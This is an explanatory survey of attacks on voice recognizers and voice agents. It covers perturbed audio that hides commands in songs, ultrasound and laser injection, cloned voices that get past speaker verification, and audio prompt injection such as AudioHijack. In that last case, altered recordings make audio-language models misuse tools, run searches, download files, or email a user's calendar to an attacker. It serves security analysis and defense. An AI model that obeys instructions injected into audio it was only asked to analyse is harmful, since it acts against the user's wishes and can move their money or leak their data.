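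The attacks succeeded with all ten commands on the online speech recognition services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, and on 16 publicly available recognizers. Another 20 commands, including "reset password", also worked on all four services. When played through a loudspeaker, all ten original commands worked on Siri and Amazon's Alexa. In the tests on online services, the added sound was on average 22 decibels quieter than the music, or about a twelfth of the music's amplitude. In the tests on devices, it was 16 decibels quieter, or about a sixth.

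The 100% success rate for the devices was measured with the loudspeaker about 10 centimeters away in a quiet office. Fang and colleagues made ten clips for each command, played each up to three times, and counted the command as a success if any clip worked, so each command had up to 30 chances. Even if each play worked only 10% of the time, at least one of 30 independent plays would succeed 96% of the time.

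They also report that an average of 6.6 of the ten clips worked for each command, which is more informative. If all plays had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 30%. If instead each clip either always worked or never did, it would be 66%. The true figure for a single play is probably between these, which is not far from Protopopov's 40% and high enough to concern a bank.

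The generous scoring also makes this result hard to compare with the survey's. Under the same rule, Fang and colleagues found that two older attacks succeeded with averages of 4.5 and 8 commands out of ten on Siri and Alexa. Wang, Yan and colleagues did not test either attack on the assistants, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

Fang and colleagues started from a very faint synthesized recording of each command and then adjusted it, so listeners might have been able to hear the commands. They asked 38 people to listen to ten clips from each of three attacks, first through laptop speakers and then through noise-canceling headphones.

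| Sound | Judged normal, speakers | Judged to contain speech, speakers | Command recognized after two hearings, speakers | Command recognized after two hearings, headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered songs | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fang and colleagues' clips | 13% | 15% | 4% | 23% |
| Older attack that averaged 8 of 10 on devices | 0% | 94% | 64% | 70% |

Most listeners noticed that something was wrong with the new clips, usually calling them noisy, but few could tell what the command was. A customer might blame a bad speaker. With the older attack, most listeners understood the command. Fang and colleagues concede that people may still detect their own clips over the air, where the added sound has to be louder.

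The faint recording may also explain why the attack works on so many systems. Fang and colleagues noticed that recognizers with fewer errors on ordinary speech tended to be easier to fool, and they suggest this is because better recognizers detect subtle sounds more readily. If so, improving recognition will not necessarily prevent the attack.

### Causing errors and choosing the words

Several newer attacks have high success rates but are untargeted, so any wrong transcript counts as a success. They can stop an assistant from transcribing its owner's speech correctly, but almost none of the possible wrong transcripts are payment commands.

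Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most convincing recent example in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. They altered a numerical description of the speech and had a program turn it back into sound, instead of adding noise to a recording. They designed the changes using only the small version of Whisper, whose word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 4.75% to 75.43%.

In a listening test, ten volunteers could not distinguish the altered clip from the original in 86% of pairs. They transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, so they still understood almost all of it. When Liao and colleagues played 100 altered sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones, the recognizer's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered sentences under the same conditions. Each clip took about 10 seconds to make, whereas Protopopov needed 11.5 hours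 to make a clip for a chosen phrase, and it worked four times in ten.

Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) also avoided adding noise in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*. They varied the internal settings of a speech synthesizer until natural-sounding speech caused transcription errors, and succeeded 98% of the time without access to the recognizer's parameters. Playing perturbed audio over the air therefore does not by itself make it harmless, but making a recognizer transcribe every word of a particular command is much harder when the audio is played in the same room.

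In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) tried both to cause transcription errors and to produce chosen phrases. Their black-box attack, which used only transcripts, made the recognizer get about half the words wrong, but it added noise with 40% to 70% of the power of the speech, which anyone would hear. They produced chosen phrases only with full access to the model, a compact version of Whisper's large model, and they fed in the audio as files.

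Their examples suggest that changing a small part of a transcript takes quieter added sound than replacing all of it. To change "call 911" to "call 999", they added sound 31 decibels quieter than the speech. To turn an unrelated literary sentence into a command to cancel a schedule, they added sound only 15 decibels quieter than the speech, which is about six times the relative amplitude used in the first example. These are single examples, but one would expect this difference because most of the first transcript was already right. A bank should therefore worry about an attacker who changes the amount in a genuine command as well as one who hides a whole command in a song.

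Untargeted attacks can also make Whisper write fluent text unrelated to the audio. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) found in *TransferBreaker* that this may happen when the model can no longer make out the sound. For example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. They point out that nothing in such a transcript shows an error. An assistant would probably ignore a subtitle credit, but a developer could not rely on attacked transcripts looking garbled.

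### Do attacks transfer between recognizers?

An attack transfers if a clip made to fool one recognizer also fools another. The less often attacks transfer, the more protection a bank gets from keeping its recognizer secret. In 2020 the evidence seemed encouraging for banks. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) noted that most papers on audio attacks had not tested transfer, and that those that had mostly reported failure. This was surprising because attacks on image models often transfer.

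*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputed the view that attacks transfer poorly between recognizers. It argued that the failed clips might have been fitted too closely to DeepSpeech, and cited an attack on an open-source recognizer that transferred to iFlytek's once the attack had been made resistant to random noise. In 2023, Wang, Yan and colleagues again found little transfer and concluded that only cloned voices, a type of injected command, worked on different assistants without being adapted to each one.

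Newer results show that an attack's success depends on how closely the target recognizer is related to the one used to make the clip, and on how the clip was made. Nafez and colleagues tested the closest relationship, in which the target is a further-trained copy of a public model. Many organizations train a public model such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the result private. The researchers did the same with four public models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the private versions with clips made using only the public ones. The added sound was at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech. Average word error rates rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, so keeping the new parameters secret offered very little protection. The private models remained vulnerable even after training on up to 1,000 hours of additional speech.

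Attacks made on one recognizer only sometimes work on a less closely related one. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that predicts what a speaker will say next and adds interfering sound while they talk. Clips made on Wav2Vec2 caused errors on HuBERT, which works in a similar way, but hardly affected Whisper. By contrast, Liao and colleagues' speech-like changes transferred from Whisper to both other designs.

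| Clips made on | Tested on | Study | Word error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Privately retrained versions | Nafez and colleagues | 92.6% on average |
| Whisper, small | Whisper, large | Liao and colleagues | 53.0% |
| Whisper, small | Wav2Vec2 | Liao and colleagues | 42.1% |
| Whisper, small | HuBERT | Liao and colleagues | 39.8% |
| Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Xie and colleagues | Up to 19.1% |
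| Wav2Vec2 and variants | Whisper, small | Xie and colleagues | Within about 1.5 points of the normal 4% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper can use the surrounding words to correct a locally damaged sound. This may protect Whisper from local interference, but it did not protect against the changes Liao and colleagues made.

All the results in the table are for untargeted attacks. For chosen commands, the old finding still holds for clips fitted to a single model by the original method. When Fang and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's attack on the four online services, it failed with every command. But Fang and colleagues' own clips worked on all four, so the finding no longer holds in general. Their success rate rose from 81% when the clips were made on one public recognizer to 99% with two at once and 100% with four. Even 81% is far more than earlier attacks would suggest, so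 the faint recording of the command probably accounts for much of the improvement.

A bank could transcribe each command with two different recognizers and act only if they agree, but this defense depends on attacks rarely transferring between recognizers. Fang and colleagues tested it with up to four recognizers, and all ten commands still got through on every service. Agreement is useful evidence against an ordinary mishearing, but an attacker can prepare a clip to fool all the recognizers.

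Retraining can make transferred attacks less effective. Nafez and colleagues retrained the private models on attacked speech and cut the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. Against an attacker who knew about the defense and trained a similar model to practice on, error rates were between 37% and 49% on the models they tested. They did not test attacks designed to produce a specific command, so the defense might do better or worse against an attacker who wants a particular payment.

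### Has anyone used perturbed audio in a real attack?

The attacks described here were experiments, and Fang and colleagues informed the companies whose systems they had fooled. These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not whether anyone has used perturbed audio to steal money or open a door.

A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that these attacks don't happen. After a successful attack, the bank's records would show a plausible command, possibly with a high confidence score, and the customer would deny having given it. Without the original recording, investigators could not easily distinguish this from a recognition error or a forgotten request. Xie and colleagues argue more generally that a system may have exploitable weaknesses even if no one has published an attack on it.

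Criminals also might not bother with perturbed audio, because they have little need to spend hours hiding a command in a song if a recording or a cloned voice will work. Perturbed audio is useful mainly when people nearby would react to a command they could understand, so an attacker who can play sounds in an empty house can use ordinary speech.

### Which attackers have a realistic chance?

The evidence is strongest for an attacker who can submit audio as a file. A bank that automatically transcribes voice messages uploaded by customers gives attackers nearly laboratory conditions, with no echo and no microphone. If the bank uses a public model, or a retrained version of one, the attacker can also practice in private. The results on four commercial services show that in 2024 an attacker could get commands of their choice transcribed without knowledge of the model, but the same clips may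 not work today because the services may have changed.

There is evidence that attacks played aloud in a room can work if the attacker can put a loudspeaker close to the device, keep the surroundings quiet and try several times. A phone left beside the assistant by a visitor would meet these conditions. A clip may take many hours to make, but the attacker only has to make it once and can then play it repeatedly. If each play has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three plays succeeds is 78%. The device must also be awake and able to carry out the command without asking for anything else.

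None of these experiments suggests that a song can reliably take over any assistant from across a noisy kitchen without anyone noticing. However, an attacker who reaches many homes does not need reliability. If a streaming service played an altered song in a million homes with a listening assistant, and the attack worked in only one home in 10,000, it would still send 100 payments.

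## What does a correct transcript show about what the user wants?

A high confidence score can be accurate for an injected command, such as a recording of the customer saying "pay Dana fifty dollars", even though the customer never asked for the payment.

### Four claims behind one command

Before it sends the money, the bank needs four claims to be true:

1. The words "pay Dana fifty dollars" were in the audio.
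2. A person who was present said them.
3. That person is entitled to make payments from the account.
4. That person meant the words as an instruction to make this payment now.

The confidence score is an estimate of the first claim only. The probability that all four are true is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) · P(2 | 1) · P(3 | 1, 2) · P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Each factor after the first is the probability that a claim is true, given that the earlier ones are. Suppose the first factor is 0.98, based on a well-calibrated score, and the others are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The product is 0.83. A perfect recognizer would raise the first factor to 1, but the product would rise only to 0.85.

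A high score might still be useful if it made the other claims more likely. For a recording, that depends on how often recordings and live speech get high scores:

odds of a recording after the score = odds before · P(score | recording) / P(score | live speech)

Suppose one in 1,000 payment commands is a recording, and 70% of both recordings and live commands get a confidence score above 0.95. One in 1,000 of the commands above 0.95 is then still a recording, so a high score doesn't help the bank tell recordings from live commands. Recordings could score better than live speech, because an attacker can choose a clear one. If 90% of recordings and 70% of live commands scored above 0.95, about one in 780 high-scoring commands would be a recording. A cheap loudspeaker might lower a recording's score, but an attacker can buy a better one.

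### Broadcasts and playback

In April 2017, a Burger King television advertisement made the second claim false in many homes at once. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes how an employee in the advertisement says that 15 seconds is too short to explain what is in a Whopper, then asks, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" A Google Home speaker near the television would respond by reading out the start of the Whopper's Wikipedia entry. Google had no part in the campaign. According to the award entry on the website of the advertising festival Cannes Lions (2017), the advertisement triggered thousands of devices.

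According to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), Google soon stopped its speakers from answering the advertisement, but they still answered a real person who asked the same question in the same words. Google must therefore have used something other than the transcript to tell the two apart. If it blocked that particular recording, as seems likely, the method would not work against a new one.

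The sound can also come from the assistant's own loudspeaker. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found that an Amazon Echo obeyed commands in ordinary synthetic speech that it was playing itself, for instance from a phone connected by Bluetooth. They had also tried perturbed audio, but it did not work reliably. This supports the suspicion that criminals would prefer plain speech when nobody is there to hear it.

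An Echo lowers its volume when it detects its wake word, which made long commands hard to recognize. Esposito and colleagues could not get their Echo to dial a phone number until they found a bug that kept the volume up. With the bug, they turned off lights in 93% of attempts, changed a linked calendar in 88% and called a chosen number in 73%. Every attempt to buy something on Amazon also succeeded, although one time in five the Echo misunderstood the product and they bought the wrong one. A good confidence score might have revealed those mistakes, and perhaps some of the misheard phone numbers, but it would not have flagged the commands that the Echo heard correctly.

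When the Echo asked for confirmation of a request, a "yes" in the same recording was enough. People in the house were a better safeguard. In a trial in three households, everyone in the same room heard the commands, but nobody two or more rooms away did. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity.

### Commands that nobody can hear

Having people at home doesn't help if the command is inaudible. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) sent spoken commands to devices as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. Microphones slightly distort such signals, and the distortion recreates the speech inside the device, so the recognizer receives something close to a normal spoken command and can transcribe it correctly.

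Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched the whole command. The attack worked on nearly all of them, but the maximum distance for giving a command ranged from 4 centimeters for an iPhone 6s, where an attacker could probably pick up the phone instead, to 1.75 meters for an iPhone 4s.

In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) greatly extended the range with an ultrasound transmitter that fits in a travel bag. They tested it on 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, with 30 attempts per device in each round. About 76% of attempts succeeded at an average distance of 8.85 meters. Only a few of the 42 volunteers who listened for the transmitter heard anything, and only from within half a meter.

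Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attached a transmitter to the underside of a table and sent commands in a cloned voice to phones lying on top. Across six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S24, the median success rate was at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command. They could block more than 98% of such attacks by having the phone emit its own ultrasonic signal, which disrupted the hidden speech before it reached the recognizer.

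*Light Commands* (2020) describes an attack that uses a laser instead of sound. Microphones respond to light as well as to air pressure, so a laser beam of varying brightness can produce the same electrical signal as a voice. The attack worked on devices that used Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, at distances of more than 100 meters and through clear glass windows. The transcript can then match the recording even though nobody in the room could have heard a word.

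| Study | How the command arrived | Devices tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ultrasound through the air | 16 models | Nearly all obeyed, from at most 1.75 m |
| *Light Commands* | Laser | Devices using four assistants | Worked from more than 100 m |
| Ning and colleagues | Ultrasound through the air | 12 | About 76% success at 8.85 m on average |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Ultrasound through a tabletop | 6 phones | Median of at least 82.8% for commands |

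The newest phones in these tests came out in 2024, so later models may be harder to attack. The attacker also needs special equipment and often has to aim it or hide it near the device. These obstacles are useful, but they are unrelated to the confidence score.

### The confused deputy

The third claim can be false even when no attack equipment is involved. A house guest who says "pay Dana fifty dollars" is present, speaks clearly and may well mean it, but has no right to the customer's money. Some assistants hardly check who is speaking. Wang, Yan and colleagues note that anybody can wake Amazon's Alexa by saying its name, and that it verifies the speaker only for some sensitive operations, such as email and purchases.

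In computer security, this is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The textbook example is a compiler, a program that translates code for its users, which also has permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and this destroys the billing records. The compiler processes the request correctly and is allowed to write to the file. The flaw is that it uses its own permission to carry out a request from a user who doesn't have it.

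A voice assistant such as an Echo may have access to its owner's front door and bank account. If it obeys whatever it hears, anyone who can get sound to its microphone, including a radio station with no such access of its own, can act with the owner's authority. A better recognizer would make this problem slightly worse, because the assistant would carry out an intruder's commands more reliably.

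The usual remedy is for a program to act with the requester's authority. An operating system can often do this because requests come from logged-in accounts. Speech isn't tied to an account, so the assistant has to work out from the sound whose request it is.

### Does speaker verification fill the gap?

For speaker verification, the customer first enrolls by recording some speech, which a neural network converts into a vector, a list of numbers describing the voice. The network does the same with each new command, and the system compares the two:

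accept if cos(enrolled vector, new vector) ≥ threshold

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. So the bank is still comparing a score with a threshold, but the score is now based on the voice rather than the words.

Speaker verification can work very well against strangers who speak normally. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that the researchers trained and set to accept only 0.01% of other people's voices. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each speaker. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clips from one program, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third, thousands of times the rate for ordinary strangers. As with calibration,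 good results on ordinary voices did not carry over to an attacker's.

Phones have done better in some tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers and played the clones through a loudspeaker to try to wake Siri and Samsung's Bixby. No clone made from a short sample succeeded. Even with the best cloning method, which needed more than 20 samples of each person's speech, at least half of the clips failed. Yet every cloning method got past an open-source verifier. The researchers suggest that phones learn how their owner says one particular phrase, which is harder to copy than the general sound of a voice.

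The two studies tested different things. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that Hong and colleagues did little testing of the distortions physical playback introduces. However, the tabletop attack succeeded with voices cloned from about five seconds of speech, which suggests that phones may have lost some of their advantage since 2023. That test involved only five speakers, so it is far from conclusive.

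A bank can add two more checks: asking the caller to repeat a random phrase, which makes an old recording useless, and running a spoof detector, a program that looks for signs of computer-generated speech. Kassis and Hengartner tested this combination in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, using 474 synthetic clips that imitated 48 people. Five verifiers, including one sold by Amazon, accepted between 60% and almost 100% of the clips, while the spoof detectors let through only about 2% to 4%.

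Kassis and Hengartner then altered the clips to remove some of the signs of synthetic speech that detectors rely on. They did not need to query the systems while making the clips. The detectors let through between 12% and 66% of the altered clips, and the verifiers still accepted at least 65%. On a small sample, two commercial recognizers gave the same transcript as before for 76% and 96% of the clips, so most of the altered clips would also have passed the random-phrase check.

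To estimate the chance of getting past every check in n attempts, they used

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for a single attempt. For one detector combined with Amazon's verifier, the result was 4.9% in three attempts and 9.6% in six. For the weakest combinations, it was over 99% in six. These figures are calculations, not observed break-ins, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent. If a detector recognizes something about the cloning program itself, several clips from that program might all fail, and further attempts would help less. Even so, a 5% chance of emptying an account is high enough to attract thieves who can try many accounts. Amazon added a spoof detector to its product after hearing about the results.

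Spoof detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar cloning programs. Hong and colleagues' best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the programs it had trained on and 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. Attackers can use a program released after the bank last trained its detector.

### Attacking the verification score

An attacker can pass speaker verification without sounding like the customer. FAKEBOB, the attack in *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), alters a recording of someone else until the verifier accepts it as the target person. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) explains that FAKEBOB first estimates the acceptance threshold and then repeatedly adjusts the audio to push the score past it. An attacker can use the same approach to raise a speech recognizer's confidence in a target phrase.

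FAKEBOB succeeded in 99% of targeted attempts on both open-source and commercial systems, and it also worked over the air. Each clip took several minutes to make. Kassis and Hengartner doubt that such attacks would work against a careful bank, because they typically need hundreds or thousands of queries, and a bank can lock the account after a few failures and reveal only whether it accepted the caller. Their objection is reasonable, but the bank's limits on attempts and information would be stopping the attack, not the verification score.

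An attacker can also alter a recording of the customer's real voice so that the recognizer transcribes different words. Dar and colleagues tested whether recordings altered this way still matched the original speakers, using two speaker verifiers set to accept 0.1% of impostors. When the target phrase was "yes" or "open the door", both verifiers matched every recording to the right speaker. They matched 97% to 98% for "call emergency services", but only 44% to 75% for the longest phrases. With a short command, the transcript can therefore contain the attacker's words while the verifier correctly identifies the customer's voice, and many confirmation prompts require only a "yes". Dar and colleagues had full access to the recognizer and used audio files, so the attack would be harder in a real room.

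A verifier may also check only the voice that wakes the assistant, and not the voice that gives the command. Siri worked this way in 2017, when Zhang and colleagues trained it to respond to one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. Only 35 of them could wake Siri with "Hey Siri", but once it was awake, all 89 could tell it to make a call.

Assistants that listen continuously give an attacker more opportunities to exploit this gap, because somebody else can talk over a legitimate conversation that a customer has started. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 AI agents. They mixed a second set of instructions into the user's speech, sometimes as ultrasound and sometimes as sound that people would mistake for noise or not understand. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected instructions in an average of 69.1% of tests. The agents ran in a simulated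 environment without real payments, but the researchers also confirmed some of the attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone.

One proposed defense separates the overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same person, which doesn't require anyone to enroll their voice. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when several people were talking at once, as they might be in the customer's kitchen.

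### When the right person says the words

Even a verifier that never made a mistake about whose voice it heard could not establish the fourth claim, that the customer meant the words as an instruction to make this payment now. An old recording of the customer would correctly match. So would the customer reading a message aloud to someone across the room: "She says, 'Pay Dana fifty dollars.'" In the second case, the first three claims are true because the customer is present, has the right to make the payment and said those words, but the customer hasn't decided to pay.

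Assistants have already reacted to speech that nobody meant as an instruction. TechRadar's *What Google Home can learn from Burger King's intrusive Whopper ad* recalls a news broadcast in which someone said "Alexa", leading some Echo speakers to try to order goods from Amazon. Digiday says this happened in San Diego and that the speakers tried to order dollhouses. An Echo owner could presumably have caused the same problem by repeating the story at home, and a voice check would not have prevented it.

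Dialogue software often reports its confidence in an "intent", which a developer might mistake for a score for the fourth claim. Amazon Web Services' *ConfidenceScore*, a reference page for Amazon Lex, defines the score as "how confident Amazon Lex V2 is that an intent satisfies the user's intent". The first "intent" in that definition is a category of request, such as making a payment or checking a balance, and only the second means what the user wants.

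An intent score rates how well a request fits a category. "Pay Dana fifty dollars" fits a payment category well, so it should score highly there. If the software works only from the transcript, it will return the same score whether the customer gives the command, reads it aloud from a message or is away while a phone plays a recording. A developer could multiply a transcription confidence of 0.98 by an intent score of 0.97 and get 0.95. At best, that is the probability that the system has the right words and the right category, not the probability that the customer wants to pay.

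Some software tries to judge part of the fourth claim. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) defines device-directed speech detection as separating requests to a voice assistant from background speech and side conversations. This task needs its own classifier because a recognizer can transcribe a side conversation as accurately as a command. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites an earlier classifier by Mallidi and colleagues that had an equal error rate of 5.2%. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, an assistant would respond to about one in 19 remarks meant for somebody else and ignore about one in 19 genuine requests. Chi and colleagues reduced the error rate of a small classifier by 26% for requests that begin with a keyword and by 19% for follow-up requests without one.

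Such a classifier could prevent many accidents like the dollhouse orders. It is much less useful against an attacker, because injected commands are addressed to the device. The actor in the Burger King advertisement was speaking to Google's assistant, and a thief with a cloned voice would do the same. Knowing that a customer is speaking to the assistant also doesn't establish what they have agreed to. A customer who asks "Can you pay Dana fifty dollars?" may want the money sent, or may only want to know whether the assistant can send it.

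A customer can also give a sincere instruction to the wrong program. Esposito and colleagues opened a malicious app that imitated Alexa on an Echo, then asked people in three households to use the device as usual. The app intercepted all 41 of their commands, passed them to the real Alexa and read out its answers. Everyone noticed that the replies were slow and sometimes wrong, but they attributed this to a bug, and only one person became suspicious enough to restart the device. These people were present, entitled to use the Echo and sincere, but they did not know which program was receiving their instructions.

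## What changes when an AI model hears the audio and acts on it directly?

The checks described so far require the bank to have a transcript and a confidence score for it. Some newer voice agents don't depend on either, because a single AI model processes the audio and selects an action.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes two designs. In a chained pipeline, a recognizer turns speech into text, a language model decides how to respond, and a third program speaks the answer. The developer can store the transcript and run checks on it before the language model responds. In the other design, one model interprets the audio, calls tools and replies in speech. It could go straight from the sound of "pay Dana fifty dollars" to a request to the bank's payment system. This design is faster, and the model can use information that a transcript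 leaves out, such as tone of voice.

Developers can still request a transcript in the single-model design, but it may not match what the model acted on. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) explains that a separate recognizer produces the built-in transcript. In its example, the recognizer wrote "I had otoo accident", while the model correctly interpreted the caller's words as "auto accident". In a forum post about Google's equivalent, *Gemini Live API*, a developer describes saying "My wifi doesn't work" and getting the transcript "My wife isn't well", although the model's answer was about the wifi.

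In both cases the model was right and the transcript was wrong. An attacker would instead want the model to act on a hidden command while the transcript looks harmless. If the bank then checked the transcript's confidence score and found 0.98, that score would measure confidence in text that had no influence on the payment.

OpenAI suggests asking the model for a transcript in a separate request. In its examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as ordinary transcription if the model processes only the latest remark, and 16 to 22 times as much if it processes the whole conversation. The separate request should reduce mismatches, but it isn't an independent check, because audio that misleads the model about what to do may also mislead it about what somebody said.

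The model's own output also has a probability, but this probability describes something else:

recognizer: p(words | audio)

single model: p(reply or tool call | audio, instructions, conversation so far)

The second probability measures how strongly the model favors an action, given everything in its input. It can be high even if nobody asked for the action.

The geometric mean can also hide doubt about an important detail. Suppose a payment request takes 20 tokens, and the required format makes 18 of them almost certain, with a probability of 0.999 each. If the payee has a probability of 0.95 and the amount 0.60, the geometric mean is 0.97. With the same doubt about the amount, the four-word transcript scored 0.86.

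### When a recording becomes an instruction

Suppose a customer shares a voice message from their landlord and asks the assistant how much rent they owe. The customer only wants the assistant to analyze the recording, but the model receives the recording and the question as parts of one input and may treat something in the recording as an instruction. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. A chained pipeline can have the same problem if its language model obeys a command in the transcript, but the developer can at least see the command.

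*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, published in April 2026, describes AudioHijack, an attack that works through recordings of this kind. The attacker alters only the recording that the user shares and doesn't know what the user will ask about it. The attacker aims to make the model produce a particular reply or tool call, so the recording doesn't need to contain a spoken command, and even a perfect transcript of the landlord's message could be innocent.

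The attacker needs white-box access to the model. The researchers consider this realistic because many companies publish their models or closely related ones.

The study tested 13 publicly available models, most with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. It used a separate 15-second clip for each combination of model and target reply, and tested each clip with 100 user requests that had not been used to make it. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. These goals included making the assistant refuse to help, state falsehoods, pass on a malicious link or misuse a tool.

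SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models. The target text appeared in only 23% to 57% of its replies, depending on the goal. SpeechGPT has a vocabulary of just 1,000 audio tokens, while two similar models use more than 16,300, and the researchers think this left them less room for fine adjustments. The success rates measure how well a given clip works across many requests. Because each model and target had only one clip, they provide little evidence of how much clips vary.

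Three of the models could call tools. The ranges in the table cover two ways of phrasing the target reply.

| What the attacker wanted | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a chosen web search | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a chosen file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The 59% for Voxtral-Mini is low because the model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. The recording still usually influenced the model, since the attacker's text appeared in 89% of its replies. But the attacker controlled only the recording and could not answer the question for the user. By contrast, researchers who attacked an Amazon Echo could include a "yes" in the same recording as the command. However, nothing required Voxtral-Mini to ask, and it sent the email whenever it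 didn't.

### How realistic were the tests?

The researchers made their changes resemble the natural echo of a room. The remaining distortion was at least 28 decibels quieter than the audio, but they measured it against a copy with ordinary echo already added, not the original. They relied on computed measures of sound quality and did not ask people to listen. A customer who has never heard the original message would probably not be suspicious of a slight echo, but the claim that people cannot perceive the attack has less support here than for the clips that Qin and colleagues tested on listeners.

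Longer recordings were harder to exploit. In tests on the smallest model, the researchers tried to make the assistant say that it could not hear the audio. Altering 15 seconds of the recording worked 97% of the time when it was one minute long, but 58% of the time when it was ten minutes long. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%. Making a 15-second alteration took 32 to 107 minutes on two graphics processors, much less time than Protopopov needed for a clip that had to work over the air.

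The AudioHijack researchers supplied every clip to the models as a file, so their results apply directly to a voice message that a customer uploads. They don't show that the same clip would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a noisy kitchen, although Futurism's *The Quiet Place* suggests that attackers could hide the signal in a song or movie playing in the background.

The researchers also tested three commercial agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral AI. Their attacks caused tool misuse in 58% of trials on Microsoft's agent, 65% on Mistral's smaller agent and 41% on its larger one. They used only combinations of clip and user request that had already succeeded on a public model, whereas a real attacker can choose an effective clip but not what the user will ask.

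The 58%, 65% and 41% are therefore somewhat too high as estimates for a randomly chosen request. Attempts at tool misuse had succeeded about 85% of the time on the public versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. If the requests that failed on those models would also fail on the commercial agents, the rates fall to roughly 50%, 56% and 35%, which would still be alarming for an assistant with access to a bank account.

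All three agents were closely related to a public model whose parameters the researchers had. Mistral's larger agent used the same audio encoder as the public model but a different language model, and attempts to make it pass on an exact malicious link succeeded only 14% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their clips transfer poorly between model families, so a bank with an unrelated private model would have some protection against this particular attack.

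Other attacks work without access to the model's parameters. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker talks over the user, and 11 audio models followed the attacker's instructions in an average of 49% of tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 27%, but it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when it wasn't under attack. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of ordinary requests and had the highest rate of successful attacks. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that a model is bad at following spoken instructions.

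The user might notice this kind of attack because the models completed far fewer of users' requests during one, 25% on average compared with 76% without an attack. A customer who asked for the weather and got no forecast would know something had gone wrong, but might not know that a payment had been sent.

### Why most defenses against AudioHijack failed

The AudioHijack researchers tried several defenses, most of them adapted from methods for text or ordinary speech recognition.

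| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model about hidden instructions and give examples | Attack success fell by less than 7 points for most goals |
| Ask the model to review its own reply | Caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of genuine replies |
| Hide part of the recording and compare output probabilities | AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Filter or otherwise distort the audio and compare output probabilities | AUROC below 0.6 |
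| Inspect the model's attention | Precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.93 |

In the self-review, the model had to judge whether its reply matched the user's request or reflected an injected command. It did better with openly malicious replies but caught almost none of those in which it had refused to help or said it could not hear. Such replies look like ordinary failures. Lead author Meng Chen told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that it is very hard for these models to distinguish the user's intent from the attacker's.

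Hiding part of the recording should expose an attack that depends on the combined effect of many small changes. The detector compares the model's output probabilities before and after this masking, using a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, much as *DistriBlock* compared neighboring time steps. Even at the best setting, the equal error rate was 21%, which the researchers say limits the method's use where security is critical.

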